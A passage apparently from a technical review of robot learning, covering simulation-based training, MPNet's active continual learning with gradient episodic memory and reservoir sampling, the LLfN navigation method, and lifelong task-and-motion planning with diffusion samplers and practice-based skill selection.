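Every score improved, but by less than four points on average. The success rate on shelves stayed near 30% in both cases, which Soleymanzadeh, Liang and Zheng attribute to a lack of variety among the generator's shelves. Arranging furniture sensibly seems to matter less than including the right furniture. MoMa-NMP's collisions with chairs are consistent with this.

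The final version was trained on 3.5 million trajectories and averaged a 52.4% success rate in simulation. This was close to the rate of MPNet, an older learned planner that relies on a collision checker and took about 19 times as long. On a real arm, the final version succeeded in 48 of 50 tabletop trials, 42 of 50 with bins, 30 of 50 with articulated furniture and 18 of 50 with shelves. It reached the goal in all 200 trials, so every failure was due to a collision.

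The tabletop result is far above the 58% from simulation, so the real tabletop tasks must have been easier than the simulated ones. The shelf result, 36%, is almost the same in both settings. Soleymanzadeh, Liang and Zheng partly blame the cameras, because the planner had trained on complete point clouds, but it was already failing on most shelves in simulation, which better cameras would not have fixed.

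### Rebuilding real scenes in the simulator

Engineers can record a real room and reconstruct it in simulation instead of guessing what rooms contain. They then vary the reconstruction, train the robot in it, and return the robot to the real room. Supporters of this method, called *real-to-sim-to-real* training, expect it to replace most learning on physical robots.

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that robot models will develop as language models did. Language models first learned by imitating text, then became much more reliable through reinforcement learning, which improves a model through trial, error and reward. Vedder argues that robot models trained by imitation are unreliable and that people cannot supply corrections for every new task, so the trial and error will have to happen in a simulator built from real scenes. Vedder expresses high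 confidence in this forecast.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a commercial system that rebuilds a real task as a simulation, then varies the objects, clutter, lighting, physics and camera position to produce thousands of versions. World Labs claims that policies trained this way learn complex manipulation with no real-world training data, and that simulated tests predict which policies will fail on the robot. The company has an obvious interest in these claims because it sells models that generate 3D worlds and had bought the robotics simulation company SceniX a week before the announcement. Its *Research & Insights* page later announced that it was joining the chip maker AMD.

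The evidence for the claims is also limited. Renascence's *world labs turns one real world robot task into thousands of simulated variation* reported, citing the news site The Decoder, that robots on five platforms each ran for an hour without human help. World Labs had not published results from less controlled settings.

Results from other groups support a more moderate position. In Horizon Robotics' *Scaling Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, reinforcement learning in hundreds of generated scenes raised a pretrained robot model's real-world success rate from 21.7% to 75%. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026) concludes that synthetic data can effectively replace real data, but only "under controlled conditions". Policies trained only on data from NVIDIA's *SimFoundry* work on real robots, but adding a small amount of real data improves them, which suggests that simulation does not fully replace real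 experience.

The arm planners' results give considerable support to Vedder's view. All four planners were trained without real data, and their real-world success rates ranged from 69% to 96%. MoMa-NMP's on-policy correction added 22 points in simulation, and its teacher needs the exact position of every obstacle, which is readily available in a simulator. Rendering the sensors' blind spots in simulation added about 25 points on the real robot.

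Motion planning is well suited to training in simulation, however, because the planners try to avoid touching anything. The simulator needs accurate shapes but hardly any contact physics. Success in motion planning is therefore weak evidence that a rebuilt simulation can train a robot to pack boxes or use tools, where small errors in friction and force matter.

Even for motion planning, reconstruction would fix only some of the failures. Scanning a room with chairs would put those chairs into the training data, and ELMP's improvement in new environments, from 57.3% to 89.8%, suggests how much a planner might gain from training among the obstacles it will meet. But ELMP had exact shapes made of boxes, spheres and cylinders, while a scan contains errors and gaps. Reconstruction also would not reveal obstacles hidden from the robot's sensors during use, although training on many such scenes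 might make the robot more cautious around blind spots.

A direct test would be to scan the ten rooms from the MoMa-NMP trials, fine-tune the planner in the reconstructions and repeat the 80 trials. Neither Kan and colleagues nor Li and colleagues ran this test. Repeating the trials a month later, after people had moved the chairs, would also be useful. The robot would have to record the room again and retrain, so its own observations would still determine what it learned, even if every weight update took place in simulation.

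## Motion planners that learn from a stream of problems

All of the arm planners above finished training before the robot started work, so their developers could generate problems in any order and train on them as often as they liked. A working robot meets its problems one at a time, and to learn from one it needs some idea of what a good answer would have been. Two designs from around 2020 use the same method to limit forgetting and differ mainly in where they get these answers. MPNet gets them from a slow classical planner, while Lifelong Learning for Navigation takes them from the robot's own driving at moments when it was going well.

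### How MPNet plans

*Motion Planning Networks* (Qureshi, Miao and colleagues, 2019) splits planning between two neural networks. An encoder compresses a point cloud of the obstacles into a short vector. A planning network takes this vector, the robot's current pose and its goal pose, and outputs a new pose closer to the goal. Running it again from the new pose gives the next one. The planning network learns from paths produced by the classical planner RRT*. At each pose on a path, it is trained to output the next pose, with the squared distance between its output and the RRT* pose as the loss.

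A complete plan takes four steps:

1. The network grows one path from the start and another from the goal, taking turns. After every new pose, the program tries to join the two ends with a straight line.
2. The program deletes any pose that a straight line can bypass.
3. A collision checker tests each segment between neighbouring poses.
4. If a segment hits an obstacle, its two ends become a new start and goal, and the network plans between them.

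The last step only helps if the network can give different answers, so MPNet keeps *dropout* switched on while it plans. Dropout disables a random selection of neurons, which makes each attempt slightly different. Engineers normally use it only during training. Without replanning, MPNet's success rate is only about 60–70%.

### Calling the expert only after a failure

Batch training needs the whole set of RRT* paths in advance. Qureshi and colleagues also trained MPNet on a stream, in two ways. In continual learning, RRT* solves every problem as it arrives. In *active continual learning*, it solves only the problems that MPNet cannot. After an initial period in which the expert solves everything, the active loop runs as follows:

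1. A problem arrives, with its obstacles, start and goal.
2. MPNet attempts it. If the path passes the collision check, nobody calls the expert and the system stores no new example.
3. If MPNet fails, RRT* solves the problem.
4. The expert's path goes into a replay buffer, and the system also considers it for a smaller *episodic memory*.
5. The program computes an update from the new path, corrects it so that it does not harm performance on the episodic memory, and applies it.
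6. At regular intervals, the program also trains on a batch from the replay buffer, with the same correction.

As in DAgger, what the expert labels depends on the learner's weaknesses, but RRT* plans from the original start pose instead of from the states the learner reached. MPNet therefore receives a correct path for the problem it failed, but no example of how to recover from the point where it went wrong. This matters less than it would for a policy that drives a robot directly, because MPNet makes its mistakes on a map and the collision checker can catch them before the robot moves.

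### Gradient episodic memory

The correction in step 5 is *gradient episodic memory*, or GEM, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) developed for image classification in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. It turns the wish not to forget into a constraint on training:

minimise the loss on the new path, subject to

memory loss after the update ≤ memory loss before it.

We can check this quickly with gradients. A gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the new path, m the gradient of the average loss on the memory, and α the step size. An update of −αg changes the memory loss by about −α(g · m), where g · m is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries.

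If g · m is zero or positive, the update should not raise the memory loss, and it goes through unchanged. If it is negative, the update would make the planner worse on the stored paths. GEM then replaces g with the closest vector that satisfies the constraint:

g′ = g − [(g · m) / (m · m)] m.

Suppose the network has only two weights, with g = (3, −1) and m = (0, 1). The inner product is 3 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, so the gradients conflict. Since m · m = 1, the corrected gradient is (3, −1) + (0, 1) = (3, 0). The first weight changes by the same amount as in the original update, and the second doesn't change. With a step size of 0.1, the original update would lower the loss on the new path by about 1.0 and raise the memory loss by about 0.1. The corrected update lowers the new loss by about 0.9 and leaves the memory loss roughly unchanged.

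Qureshi and colleagues say that most of MPNet's proposed updates violate the constraint. The correction relies on small steps, because the gradient describes the loss only near the current weights. It also assumes that the memory represents the old problems fairly.

The one-line formula comes from *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018), which introduced A-GEM as a more efficient variant of GEM. The original GEM keeps a separate memory and constraint for each earlier task, so it needs a numerical solver to satisfy all the constraints at once. MPNet pools its examples into one memory, which leaves a single constraint. This constraint protects average performance, so the worst-affected task gets less protection than it would from separate constraints. In the earlier table-and-shelf example, it would allow an update that worsens performance on shelf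 problems if performance on table problems improves enough to compensate.

In GEM's original tests, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 successive tasks, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. Average accuracy after the last task was 53% with ordinary training and 86% with GEM. With five passes over each task's data instead of one, ordinary training fell to 43% because the extra passes made forgetting worse, while GEM reached 89%.

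Plain replay, tested later in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019), did better still. It averages the gradient on new examples with the gradient on stored ones. If the memory gradient in the example above were (0, 4), GEM would still produce (3, 0), which only keeps the old loss from rising. The average would be (1.5, 1.5), which also reduces it. On an image-recognition benchmark, replay beat A-GEM by 1.7 percentage points with one stored example per class and by more than 5 points with 13 per class.

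MPNet both replays old paths and corrects the updates. Qureshi and colleagues found that replay reduced forgetting further, but they do not report how much each part contributes. *GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA* (2026) applies similar update corrections to LoRA, which fine-tunes a large model by training a small set of added weights.

### Choosing what to remember

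The constraint can only protect performance on examples like those in the memory. MPNet fills its memory by *reservoir sampling*, which keeps a random sample of fixed size from a stream of unknown length. If the memory holds k examples, the first k go in. After that, the i-th example enters with probability k/i and replaces a randomly chosen stored example.

This rule gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the memory. Suppose that after i − 1 examples, each has a chance of k/(i − 1). The i-th example enters the memory with probability k/i and, if it enters, replaces any given stored example with probability 1/k, so each stored example is lost with probability 1/i. An older example is therefore still in the memory with probability k/(i − 1) × (i − 1)/i = k/i, the same as the new example. The memory is always a uniform random sample of past examples, so its mix of problems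 approximates that of the stream, even if nobody knew the mix in advance.

The method is weakest on rare problems, as *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) notes. Suppose 10 of the first 1,000 problems involve drawers and the memory holds 100 problems. On average, the memory will contain one drawer problem, but there is about a 35% chance it will contain none, in which case the constraint does nothing specifically for drawers.

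With active learning, only the initial demonstrations and problems that MPNet failed can enter the memory, so a skill it mastered early has little protection against being forgotten. The loop can partly repair this loss, because the planner will then fail on a problem that needs the skill, and the expert will supply a new path.

Qureshi and colleagues compared reservoir sampling with three other rules for choosing which examples to store, using a simple two-dimensional environment. Storing the examples with the largest prediction errors worked badly because it made the constraint almost impossible to satisfy. Reservoir sampling did slightly better than the other two rules. *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (2018) had already reported that storing surprising examples leads to catastrophic forgetting, because those are the examples a system has not yet learned.

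A replay buffer can limit forgetting even when it holds only a small sample of past data. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018), a buffer of 5 million frames from a stream of 900 million allowed only slightly more forgetting than one of 450 million. Reservoir sampling is still used in driving. *Escaping Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Online Continual Learning for Motion Forecasting* (2025) uses it to fill the long-term memory of a motion-forecasting network.

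### Continual against batch training

MPNet had lower success rates when it learned from a stream of problems. The results below are for new problems in scenes from the training set. The rigid body is a flat shape that moves and turns in a plane, and Baxter is a robot with seven-joint arms.

| | Batch | Continual | Active continual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D | 99.3% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Complex 2D | 99.7% | 83.4% | 84.4% |
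| Complex 3D | 99.1% | 89.9% | 96.6% |
| Rigid body | 94.2% | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Baxter arm | 87.8% | 78.6% | – |

Forgetting may not be the main reason for the gap, because the continual versions trained for only about 10 epochs (passes over the data) and the batch version for 100. Qureshi and colleagues report that success rates were similar when all versions trained for the same number of epochs, but they give no figures.

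However, a robot that goes through its problems 100 times is not strictly learning from a stream. It has to store the paths, and a robot that can store them all could also run batch training at night. Qureshi and colleagues describe MPNet's replay buffer as keeping every expert path. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the loop reduces the need for expert labels than that it works with little memory.

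Active learning used fewer expert paths than continual learning and still did better in all four environments where both ran. A likely reason is that, after the initial demonstrations, the expert supplied paths only for problems that were hard for MPNet. This resembles the importance weighting described earlier, but the planner's failures set the weights, so nobody has to know the true mix of problems.

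### A classical planner as a fallback

The neural planner can fail to find a valid path even after many attempts, so Qureshi and colleagues added a fallback. If replanning with the network fails a fixed number of times, RRT* replans the segments that are still blocked. With this fallback, the batch-trained planner solved all the test problems in the four benchmark environments, in both familiar and new scenes. Qureshi and colleagues report no fallback result for the Baxter arm.

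The fallback added little time because the network had already solved most of each problem. In the complex 2D scenes, it raised the average planning time from 0.04 to 0.13 seconds. BIT*, a faster classical planner than RRT*, needed 1.79 seconds to find a path of similar length. For the rigid body, planning took 0.42 seconds with the fallback and 7.16 seconds with BIT*.

RRT* is *probabilistically complete*, meaning that if a path exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. Qureshi and colleagues argue that MPNet with the fallback is too. Their proof assumes that a path exists between the two ends of every blocked segment. This assumption could fail if the network places a pose in a pocket of free space with no way out. RRT* would then search that segment forever, even though the original problem has a solution. Running RRT* on the whole problem after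 a time limit would avoid this failure.

A fallback is also useful for online adaptation. When the planner fails on a problem in the active loop, the robot can follow the expert's path and the planner can train on it, so the robot can finish its job while it learns. However, the tests did not combine the fallback with online learning; the 100% figures come from a planner that had finished training.

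### What the MPNet tests left out

In the 2D, 3D and rigid-body tests, the training problems came from a fixed collection of 100 scenes with 4,000 paths each. MPNet performed almost the same in ten new scenes as in familiar ones, so it can handle new scenes of the same kind. In complex 2D, for example, the continual version scored 83.8% in new scenes and 83.4% in familiar ones. The Baxter tests used the same ten scenes as training, with new starts and goals.

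None of these experiments changed the conditions after deployment, such as by giving the robot a worse camera, moving it to a building with different furniture, or returning it to an old building after months elsewhere. The results show how well MPNet learns from data that arrive in sequence, but they provide very little evidence about whether it would recover from distribution shift.

MPNet's way of detecting failure would also be a problem in a real room. It calls the expert only when a path fails the collision check. If the camera misses a chair leg, a path through the leg passes the check, and the expert isn't called. Calling it wouldn't help anyway, because it would plan on the same faulty map. To learn about the chair, the robot would have to detect the actual collision and correct the map before requesting a path from the expert.

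### Learning from the robot's own good moments

*A Lifelong Learning Approach to Mobile Robot Navigation* (Liu, Xiao and Stone, 2020) presents Lifelong Learning for Navigation (LLfN), a method meant to let a small wheeled robot improve using only its own computer, without an expert's help. LLfN leaves the robot's classical planners unchanged. A global planner finds a route on the map, and a local planner, the dynamic window approach (DWA), samples speeds and turning rates to follow it. When DWA finds no safe command, it slows down, turns on the spot or backs up before trying again, and it repeats this every time the robot returns to the same bottleneck.

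LLfN trains a small neural network to get the robot through these places. The network takes a laser scan and a target point one metre ahead on the route, and outputs a speed and a turning rate. Its training data come from DWA's own driving:

1. DWA drives while a buffer records the last 300 scans and commands.
2. The program checks the command in the middle of the buffer. If it was poor, the program searches the buffer for the most similar scan at which DWA drove well.
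3. It stores that scan and its command as a training example.
4. After the robot has finished with an environment, the network learns to copy the stored commands. GEM corrects the updates, with a separate constraint for each earlier environment.

In use, the robot follows DWA whenever DWA proposes a forward speed of at least 0.15 metres per second. DWA's recovery manoeuvres are all slower than that, and the network takes over when one of them would start. The learned part is therefore the fallback, the reverse of MPNet. This limits the harm a bad update can do, because the network has no control wherever DWA drives well.

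The training memory holds 300 examples, divided equally among the environments so far, so after three environments each gets 100. When space runs out, the program keeps the examples whose scans were most similar to a trouble spot. Reservoir sampling would instead fill most of the memory with whatever the robot met most often. The memory and the recording buffer together never hold more than 600 data points. Training took less than two minutes on the robot's ordinary processor.

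### Results in successive environments

Liu and colleagues first ran 198 simulated trials in three environments, one with dense obstacles, one with a narrow passage and one with a sharp turn into another room. They compared LLfN with sequential training, which learns each environment in turn without guarding against forgetting. Sequential training learned new environments faster than LLfN but got worse in the old ones, while LLfN kept its earlier performance.

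They then repeated the test with a real robot in three physical environments, with five runs per method in each. The table shows the average time to reach the goal after training on all three. The last column is for a version that saves a separate copy of the network after training on each environment, so it cannot forget the earlier ones.

| | DWA alone | Sequential training | LLfN | Separate copies |
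|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 38.4 s | 39.1 s | 28.3 s | 30.2 s |
| Environment 2 | 28.1 s | 49.4 s | 20.0 s | 23.4 s |
| Environment 3 | 39.8 s | 21.1 s | 21.8 s | 21.1 s |

LLfN cut DWA's times by 26%, 29% and 45%, with no collisions or recovery manoeuvres. After sequential training, the robot took 76% longer in the second environment than with DWA alone and averaged 0.8 collisions per run, compared with 0.2 for DWA. The switching rule did not prevent this, because it gives the network control in the places where DWA performs poorly, and the network had forgotten how to navigate them.

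LLfN was also faster than the separate copies in the first two environments. Liu and colleagues suggest that later experience improved its driving in earlier environments, which GEM allows, but five runs each are too few to confirm this.

The robot always drove from the same start to the same goal among fixed obstacles, and its final test was in the environments where it had trained. During training, people also told it which environment it was in. The experiment shows that a robot can improve at three familiar routes without forgetting any of them, which would be useful in a warehouse. It did not test the robot in a new environment, or in a familiar one with the obstacles moved.

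### What self-supplied labels can and cannot teach

LLfN can learn to do regularly what DWA does only occasionally. If DWA gets through a gap on some approaches and stalls on others, the network learns from the commands that worked. Collecting these labels requires only driving, and they come from the real robot, with its own sensors and wheels.

The data cannot include a manoeuvre that DWA never performs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the base planner is incompetent everywhere, but it can also fail in a particular place. If getting out of a corner requires a three-point turn and DWA never makes one, more driving won't help. MPNet's expert, RRT*, doesn't have this limit. It can solve problems that are new to both planners if it has enough time and a correct map.

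The labels also depend on how the program scores driving. LLfN uses speed alone, so a robot gets a poor score for passing a glass door slowly and carefully but, until it hits the glass, a good score for driving quickly towards it.

Liu and colleagues argue that a stored example cannot harm the network, because its command scored well. But that score applies to one scan, and the network will have to act on a different one. Two scans can look nearly identical even when one passage is wide enough for the robot and the other is slightly too narrow, so a command that worked in the first may be wrong in the second. The physical results suggest that this was rare on the three test routes, but they cannot show how often it would happen elsewhere.

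DWA drives the robot while LLfN collects data, so the network's mistakes cannot corrupt its own training set. However, the network never gets corrections for the states that its own errors lead to, so it remains exposed to state drift. Letting the network drive would provide those states, but a planner that keeps only successful runs may then collect very little data on the tasks where it needs data most. The household planner in the next section has this problem.

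### Navigation systems in 2025 and 2026

Robots in newer systems label their own data in other ways. In *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a robot learns how well its wheels grip different kinds of ground by comparing its commanded motion with its estimated motion. If it commands 1 metre per second and estimates that it is moving at 0.6 metres per second, the label for forward grip is 0.6. The label is valid even when the robot drives badly, so it can also learn from getting stuck in mud. A conventional planner uses the grip model to choose the commands.

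The system stores no old data. Instead, a generative network produces imitations of previously seen terrain, and the previous grip model labels them. Later models could therefore learn the old model's mistakes, so the system estimates the uncertainty of each generated sample and uses only the reliable ones to update the generator. In trials on a real wheeled robot, the system adapted to a series of environments with reduced forgetting.

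*AllDayNav* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lets a four-legged robot set its own tasks. It starts with a navigation model trained on 50,000 simulated trajectories. In a new building, the robot stores images of what it sees. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, then writes instructions such as "Go to the red sofa" and picks a matching image as the goal. The robot tries to reach the goal and earns a reward if it stops where its camera view is similar enough to the goal image. Reinforcement learning then updates the navigation model. Unlike LLfN, AllDayNav can discover behaviour that no earlier planner demonstrated.

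The robot's success rate on 100 instructions it had not trained on rose from 58% to 96% in a laboratory, from 60% to 97% in a living room and from 49% to 87% in a home. In simulation, Yin and colleagues also altered the scene suddenly, which the older studies had not done. Success on the robot's self-set tasks dropped from 98.9% to 68.5%, then recovered to 96.4% as training continued.

In these figures, a run counts as successful if the reward model gives a positive reward, so the same image comparison both trains and grades the robot. A room with two similar sofas could cause errors in both training and grading. People checked the choice of goal images in one simulated scene and found few errors, but that check does not independently confirm that the robot arrived. Yin and colleagues do not report whether the robot could still navigate the laboratory after learning the home. Online learning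 used eight H100 GPUs, and the robot sent its camera images to a remote server over 5G, whereas LLfN needed only the onboard computer.

Like MPNet, other recent planners act on failure, but they respond to it differently. *Self-Evolutionary Replanning for Failure-Aware Motion Planning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a motion planner's parameters and loss weights. It starts with small numerical updates, and a vision-language model revises the settings when those stop helping. The system then saves the successful recovery to guide later ones. *RetroNav* (2026) involves no training. After a failure, a language-model agent reviews the robot's earlier decisions against what it has learned about the scene and writes a short brief for the next attempt.

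*NavHarness* (2026) stores experience as written notes about each house. In simulated tours of 36 houses, its success rate was 80.5%, compared with 72.8% for a version that kept only maps and task records. New notes cannot cause catastrophic forgetting because no weights change, but they can go out of date. According to *EvoNav-Bench* (2026), the house stays the same in existing benchmarks that give a robot a series of tasks in one house. NavHarness used one of these benchmarks, so its score does not show how much the notes would help after the house changed.

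## A household task planner that learns from its own attempts

MPNet could call RRT* when it failed, and LLfN could copy the better actions of a working classical planner. A household robot that fails to put the cups away may have no source of correct plans, in which case it can learn only from its own successful attempts.

In *Embodied Lifelong Learning for Task and Motion Planning*, Mendez-Mendez, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2023) studied a simulated household robot that learned from its own attempts. Some of their planners kept everything they had learned and still failed to improve, because a planner's own choices determined what data it received.

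### Planning a chore

Suppose that the chore is to put a cup in a cupboard. *Task and motion planning* divides the problem in two. A symbolic planner works with facts such as "the cup is on the table" and with actions that have preconditions and effects. It returns a *skeleton*, which is a list of actions with the details missing:

1. Move to the cup.
2. Pick up the cup.
3. Move to the cupboard.
4. Place the cup in the cupboard.

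The missing details are numbers called *continuous parameters*, such as where the robot stands relative to the cup, the angle at which it holds the cup, and how far it extends the gripper. A *sampler* proposes values for them, and a simulator checks whether the action would work.

The planner from Mendez-Mendez and colleagues fills in the skeleton one action at a time. If the simulator rejects a proposal, the sampler makes another. After a fixed number of failures at one step, the planner goes back and changes the previous step. If one proposal in ten succeeds at each of four independent steps, settling one step at a time takes about 40 proposals on average, while guessing complete plans takes 10,000 attempts.

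The steps of a real chore are rarely independent. In one of their illustrations, a robot has to fit two blocks into an L-shaped container. The short block fits in either arm of the L, but the long block fits only in the long arm. Putting the short block in the long arm is a valid action that ruins the plan, and the problem shows up only when the planner repeatedly fails to place the long block. Their 2D experiments allow 100 tries per step, so such a mistake can waste 100 proposals.

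They therefore train the samplers on parameters from completed plans. A sampler trained this way learned to put the short block in the short arm, even though its input did not include the long block.

### Scoring the robot before it learns

Continual-learning experiments usually train a network on a series of tasks and then test it on the same tasks, as the rotated-digit test of gradient episodic memory did. Mendez-Mendez and colleagues do not separate training from testing. Their robot receives a stream of new problems and attempts each one with its current samplers and a limited number of proposals. The researchers record the result before the robot can learn from the attempt.

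The score is the total number of problems solved for a given total number of proposals, so failures in the robot's first weeks count as much as later ones. Problems never repeat, but forgetting still lowers the score if the lost knowledge would have helped with a new problem.

### Generic and specialized samplers

Mendez-Mendez and colleagues train two kinds of sampler, either of which could choose the next cup grasp for a robot that has handled hundreds of books and three cups. A *generic* sampler pools the data for a skill across all types of object. It learns quickly, but may miss that a cup needs a different grasp from a book. A *specialized* sampler learns from cups alone, so it can become more accurate but has very little data at first.

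Each sampler is a small diffusion model. During training, the program adds random noise to the parameters of a successful action, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy parameters and the state of the objects involved. To propose new parameters, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in 100 steps. A diffusion model can represent several separate good options, such as two different grasps. A network that predicted one average value might choose a point between the two grasps that doesn't work.

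Mendez-Mendez and colleagues first trained the samplers on fixed sets of demonstrations from five 2D domains. The table shows the average number of proposals per new problem, with a limit of 10,000. The mixture combines both kinds of sampler. The uniform sampler picks parameters at random, without training.

| | 50 training problems | 500 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3,064 | 3,064 | 3,064 |
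| Specialized | 3,970 | 2,072 | 1,161 |
| Generic | 2,538 | 1,830 | 1,130 |
| Mixture | 1,904 | 1,470 | 1,097 |

The choice of sampler hardly matters with enough data, but with 50 training problems, the specialized samplers solved 77.0% of the new problems, compared with 92.8% for uniform random sampling. Random sampling is slow, but it eventually tries everything, while a poorly trained sampler can keep repeating the same bad proposals.

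### Weights from measured errors

To combine the samplers, the robot needs an estimate of how reliable each one is in the current situation. Mendez-Mendez and colleagues give each sampler an additional output that predicts simple geometric facts about a proposed action, such as how far the robot will stand from the nearest point of the cup. The program can calculate the true values from the state and the proposed parameters, so it can measure the prediction error before running the slow simulation. A large error suggests that the sampler was trained on little data from similar situations.

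The errors set the weights of a mixture:

p_mix(φ) = [ρ_g · p_g(φ) + ρ_s · p_s(φ)] / (ρ_g + ρ_s).

Here φ stands for the proposed parameters, and p_g and p_s are the distributions of the generic and specialized samplers. The weights ρ_g and ρ_s measure reliability. In the 2D tests, each weight is 1 divided by the root-mean-square prediction error. Both samplers make a proposal, the program measures both errors, and a weighted random draw picks one of the proposals. If the generic predictor's error is 0.3 and the specialized predictor's is 0.1, then ρ_g is about 3.3 and ρ_s is 10, so the robot uses the generic proposal 25% of the time and the specialized one 75% of the time.

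The geometric facts describe what the action is meant to achieve but leave out other objects that might get in the way, so an accurate prediction does not guarantee a good proposal. In tests on fixed data with few training problems, the method still needed fewer proposals than five other ways of setting the weights, including one that trained a classifier on outcomes from the test problems themselves.

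In the 2D tests, the mixture had a third component, the uniform sampler, whose error was fixed at the level of random guessing. When the robot met an unfamiliar type of object, it drew half of its proposals from the generic sampler and half from the uniform one.

### Learning through a sequence of chores

In the main 2D experiment, the robot worked through five domains in turn, with 500 problems in each. It put books on a shelf, cups in a cupboard, boxes in the end pockets of a tray, long sticks in a container and small blocks in a bin. It could pick up a cup only by the handle. Mendez-Mendez and colleagues ran the sequence with 10 random seeds, changing the order of the domains each time, and updated the samplers after every 50 problems.

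They compared three kinds of update. *Fine-tuning* continues training the current model on the new data alone. *Retraining* starts a new model and trains it on all the data collected so far. *Replay* continues training the current model on a balanced mix of old and new examples, without the constraint that gradient episodic memory adds.

Only the mixture solved problems more efficiently than uniform sampling. The specialized samplers worked reasonably well but learned slowly. Fine-tuning did much worse than retraining because the models forgot earlier domains, and this hurt performance most when the generic or specialized samplers were used alone. Replay matched retraining using only 100 epochs per update instead of 1,000.

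A second experiment used BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of simulated household activities. The robot faced 10 families of 96 problems each, including putting leftovers away, collecting cans and unpacking a suitcase. Mendez-Mendez and colleagues ran the sequence four times. The robot would almost never complete these chores with random parameters, so it started with hand-written samplers and returned to them whenever it met a new type of object. The learned mixture improved on the hand-written samplers as the robot gained experience. Some chores were simplified, since actions such as opening and cleaning always succeeded if their symbolic preconditions held.

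### When failures produce no data

The generic sampler failed in the 2D sequence even with full retraining on every example the robot had collected, so forgetting cannot explain the failure. An inability to learn the tasks cannot explain it either, because the same kind of sampler had done better than random choice with demonstrations from only 50 problems.

The source of the data had changed, because in the sequence the robot had to produce its own successes. Its first samplers overfitted to the few types of object it had already handled, so when a new type arrived, they proposed parameters that suited the old ones. The robot solved nothing, so it had no useful examples of the new type to learn from at the next update. This is a *self-generated data feedback loop*, in which a model's behaviour determines what data it gets, and those data then shape its behaviour.

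The arithmetic shows how quickly the data can dry up. Suppose that a robot can grasp an object only from the side, that a side grasp works 80% of the time, and that the robot has 50 proposals. If the sampler proposes the side with probability q, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − 0.8q)⁵⁰.

| Proposals from the side | Chance of any success |
|---|---|
| 25% | over 99.99% |
| 12.5% | 99.5% |
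| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

If a uniform sampler would propose the side a quarter of the time, it would almost certainly succeed, but training on other objects can make success rare. A chore with four such objects is much harder. With 50 proposals for each object, the chance of finishing is about 1.2% when q is 1%, and about two in a million when q is 0.1%. The samplers learn only from completed plans, so the robot learns nothing from putting away three cups correctly if it fails with the fourth.

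The loop can also help the robot. Suppose that the robot has 500 old examples, each solved problem adds one new example, and retraining makes the sampler propose the side grasp as often as it appears in the data. If the sampler initially proposes that grasp 0.1% of the time, the robot solves about two of the first 50 one-object problems, seven of the next 50 and 25 of the 50 after that. But if the initial rate is 0.001%, the chance of even one success in 500 problems is 18%. Whether the robot ever learns the grasp therefore depends on how often the sampler proposes it by chance, before retraining makes it more likely.

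Drawing half of the proposals from the uniform sampler prevents the worst case by keeping q at 12.5% or more, however poorly the trained sampler performs. The 2D mixture did this for unfamiliar objects, but the generic sampler on its own did not, so the experiment does not show how much of the mixture's advantage came from its measured errors and how much from random exploration. A generic sampler with the same share of uniform proposals would have been a useful comparison. In the tests on fixed data, a mixture with equal weights solved the most problems, which Mendez-Mendez and colleagues attribute to its greater use of the uniform sampler.

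### Exploring and finishing the chore

A robot doing a chore should use the grasp most likely to work, even if it would learn more from trying another. This is the conflict between *exploitation*, which uses current knowledge, and *exploration*, which tries to improve it. If the robot uses a single sampler for both, it can explore only by trying grasps that are less likely to work during the chore.

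Wang, Garrett and colleagues (2018), in *Active model learning and diverse action sampling for task and motion planning*, had already separated choosing actions for learning from choosing them for planning. Their system learns skills such as pouring with a statistical model that estimates both how well a set of parameters will work and how uncertain that estimate is. While learning, it tries parameters near the estimated boundary between success and failure, or where the model is very uncertain. While planning, it chooses parameters that are likely to succeed but differ from one another. The variety is useful because the usual best choice may be impossible in a particular scene. For example, gripping an object from above may usually be the most reliable grasp, but it may not be possible inside a cupboard.

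In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Kumar, Silver and colleagues (2024) applied this separation to a robot that practises when nobody has given it a task. They call their method Estimate, Extrapolate and Situate (EES). They point out that the 2023 robot had no free time and no separate sampler for exploration. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez worked on both studies.

During free time, the robot selects a skill, plans its way to a state where it can use that skill, and tries it once. On average, it draws the skill's parameters from a broad starting distribution half the time and otherwise chooses them using what it has learned. During a task, it draws 100 candidates for these parameters from the starting distribution and uses the one that a trained classifier rates highest.

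EES also gets more information from each attempt. The classifier learns from failures as well as successes, and each skill has its own success test, so a good grasp counts as a success even if the robot later drops the cup. Both features make the robot less likely to run out of useful data. The method still relies on a reasonable starting distribution. If that distribution proposes the side grasp 0.1% of the time, the 100 candidates have only about a 10% chance of including one.

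### Choosing a skill to practise

Practising whichever skill fails most often can waste the robot's time, because the skill may be impossible or irrelevant. EES instead predicts how much practice would improve the robot's performance on its tasks:

1. Estimate how often each skill currently succeeds.
2. Extrapolate from recent improvement to predict the success rate after more practice.
3. Situate the skill by calculating how that improvement would change the chance of completing the tasks people have given the robot.

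The chance that a plan works is the product of its skills' success rates. If a plan needs three skills that succeed 90%, 50% and 80% of the time, it works 36% of the time. Raising the second rate to 60% would increase this to 43%, while raising the third to 90% would increase it only to about 41%. An impossible skill soon stops seeming worth practicing because practice does not improve it.

In three simulated environments, EES learned from fewer attempts than seven alternatives. It also changed what it practised when the task changed. When there were two toys to put in a bin, the robot practised sweeping them in together. When there was only one, it practised dropping the toy in by hand instead of sweeping.

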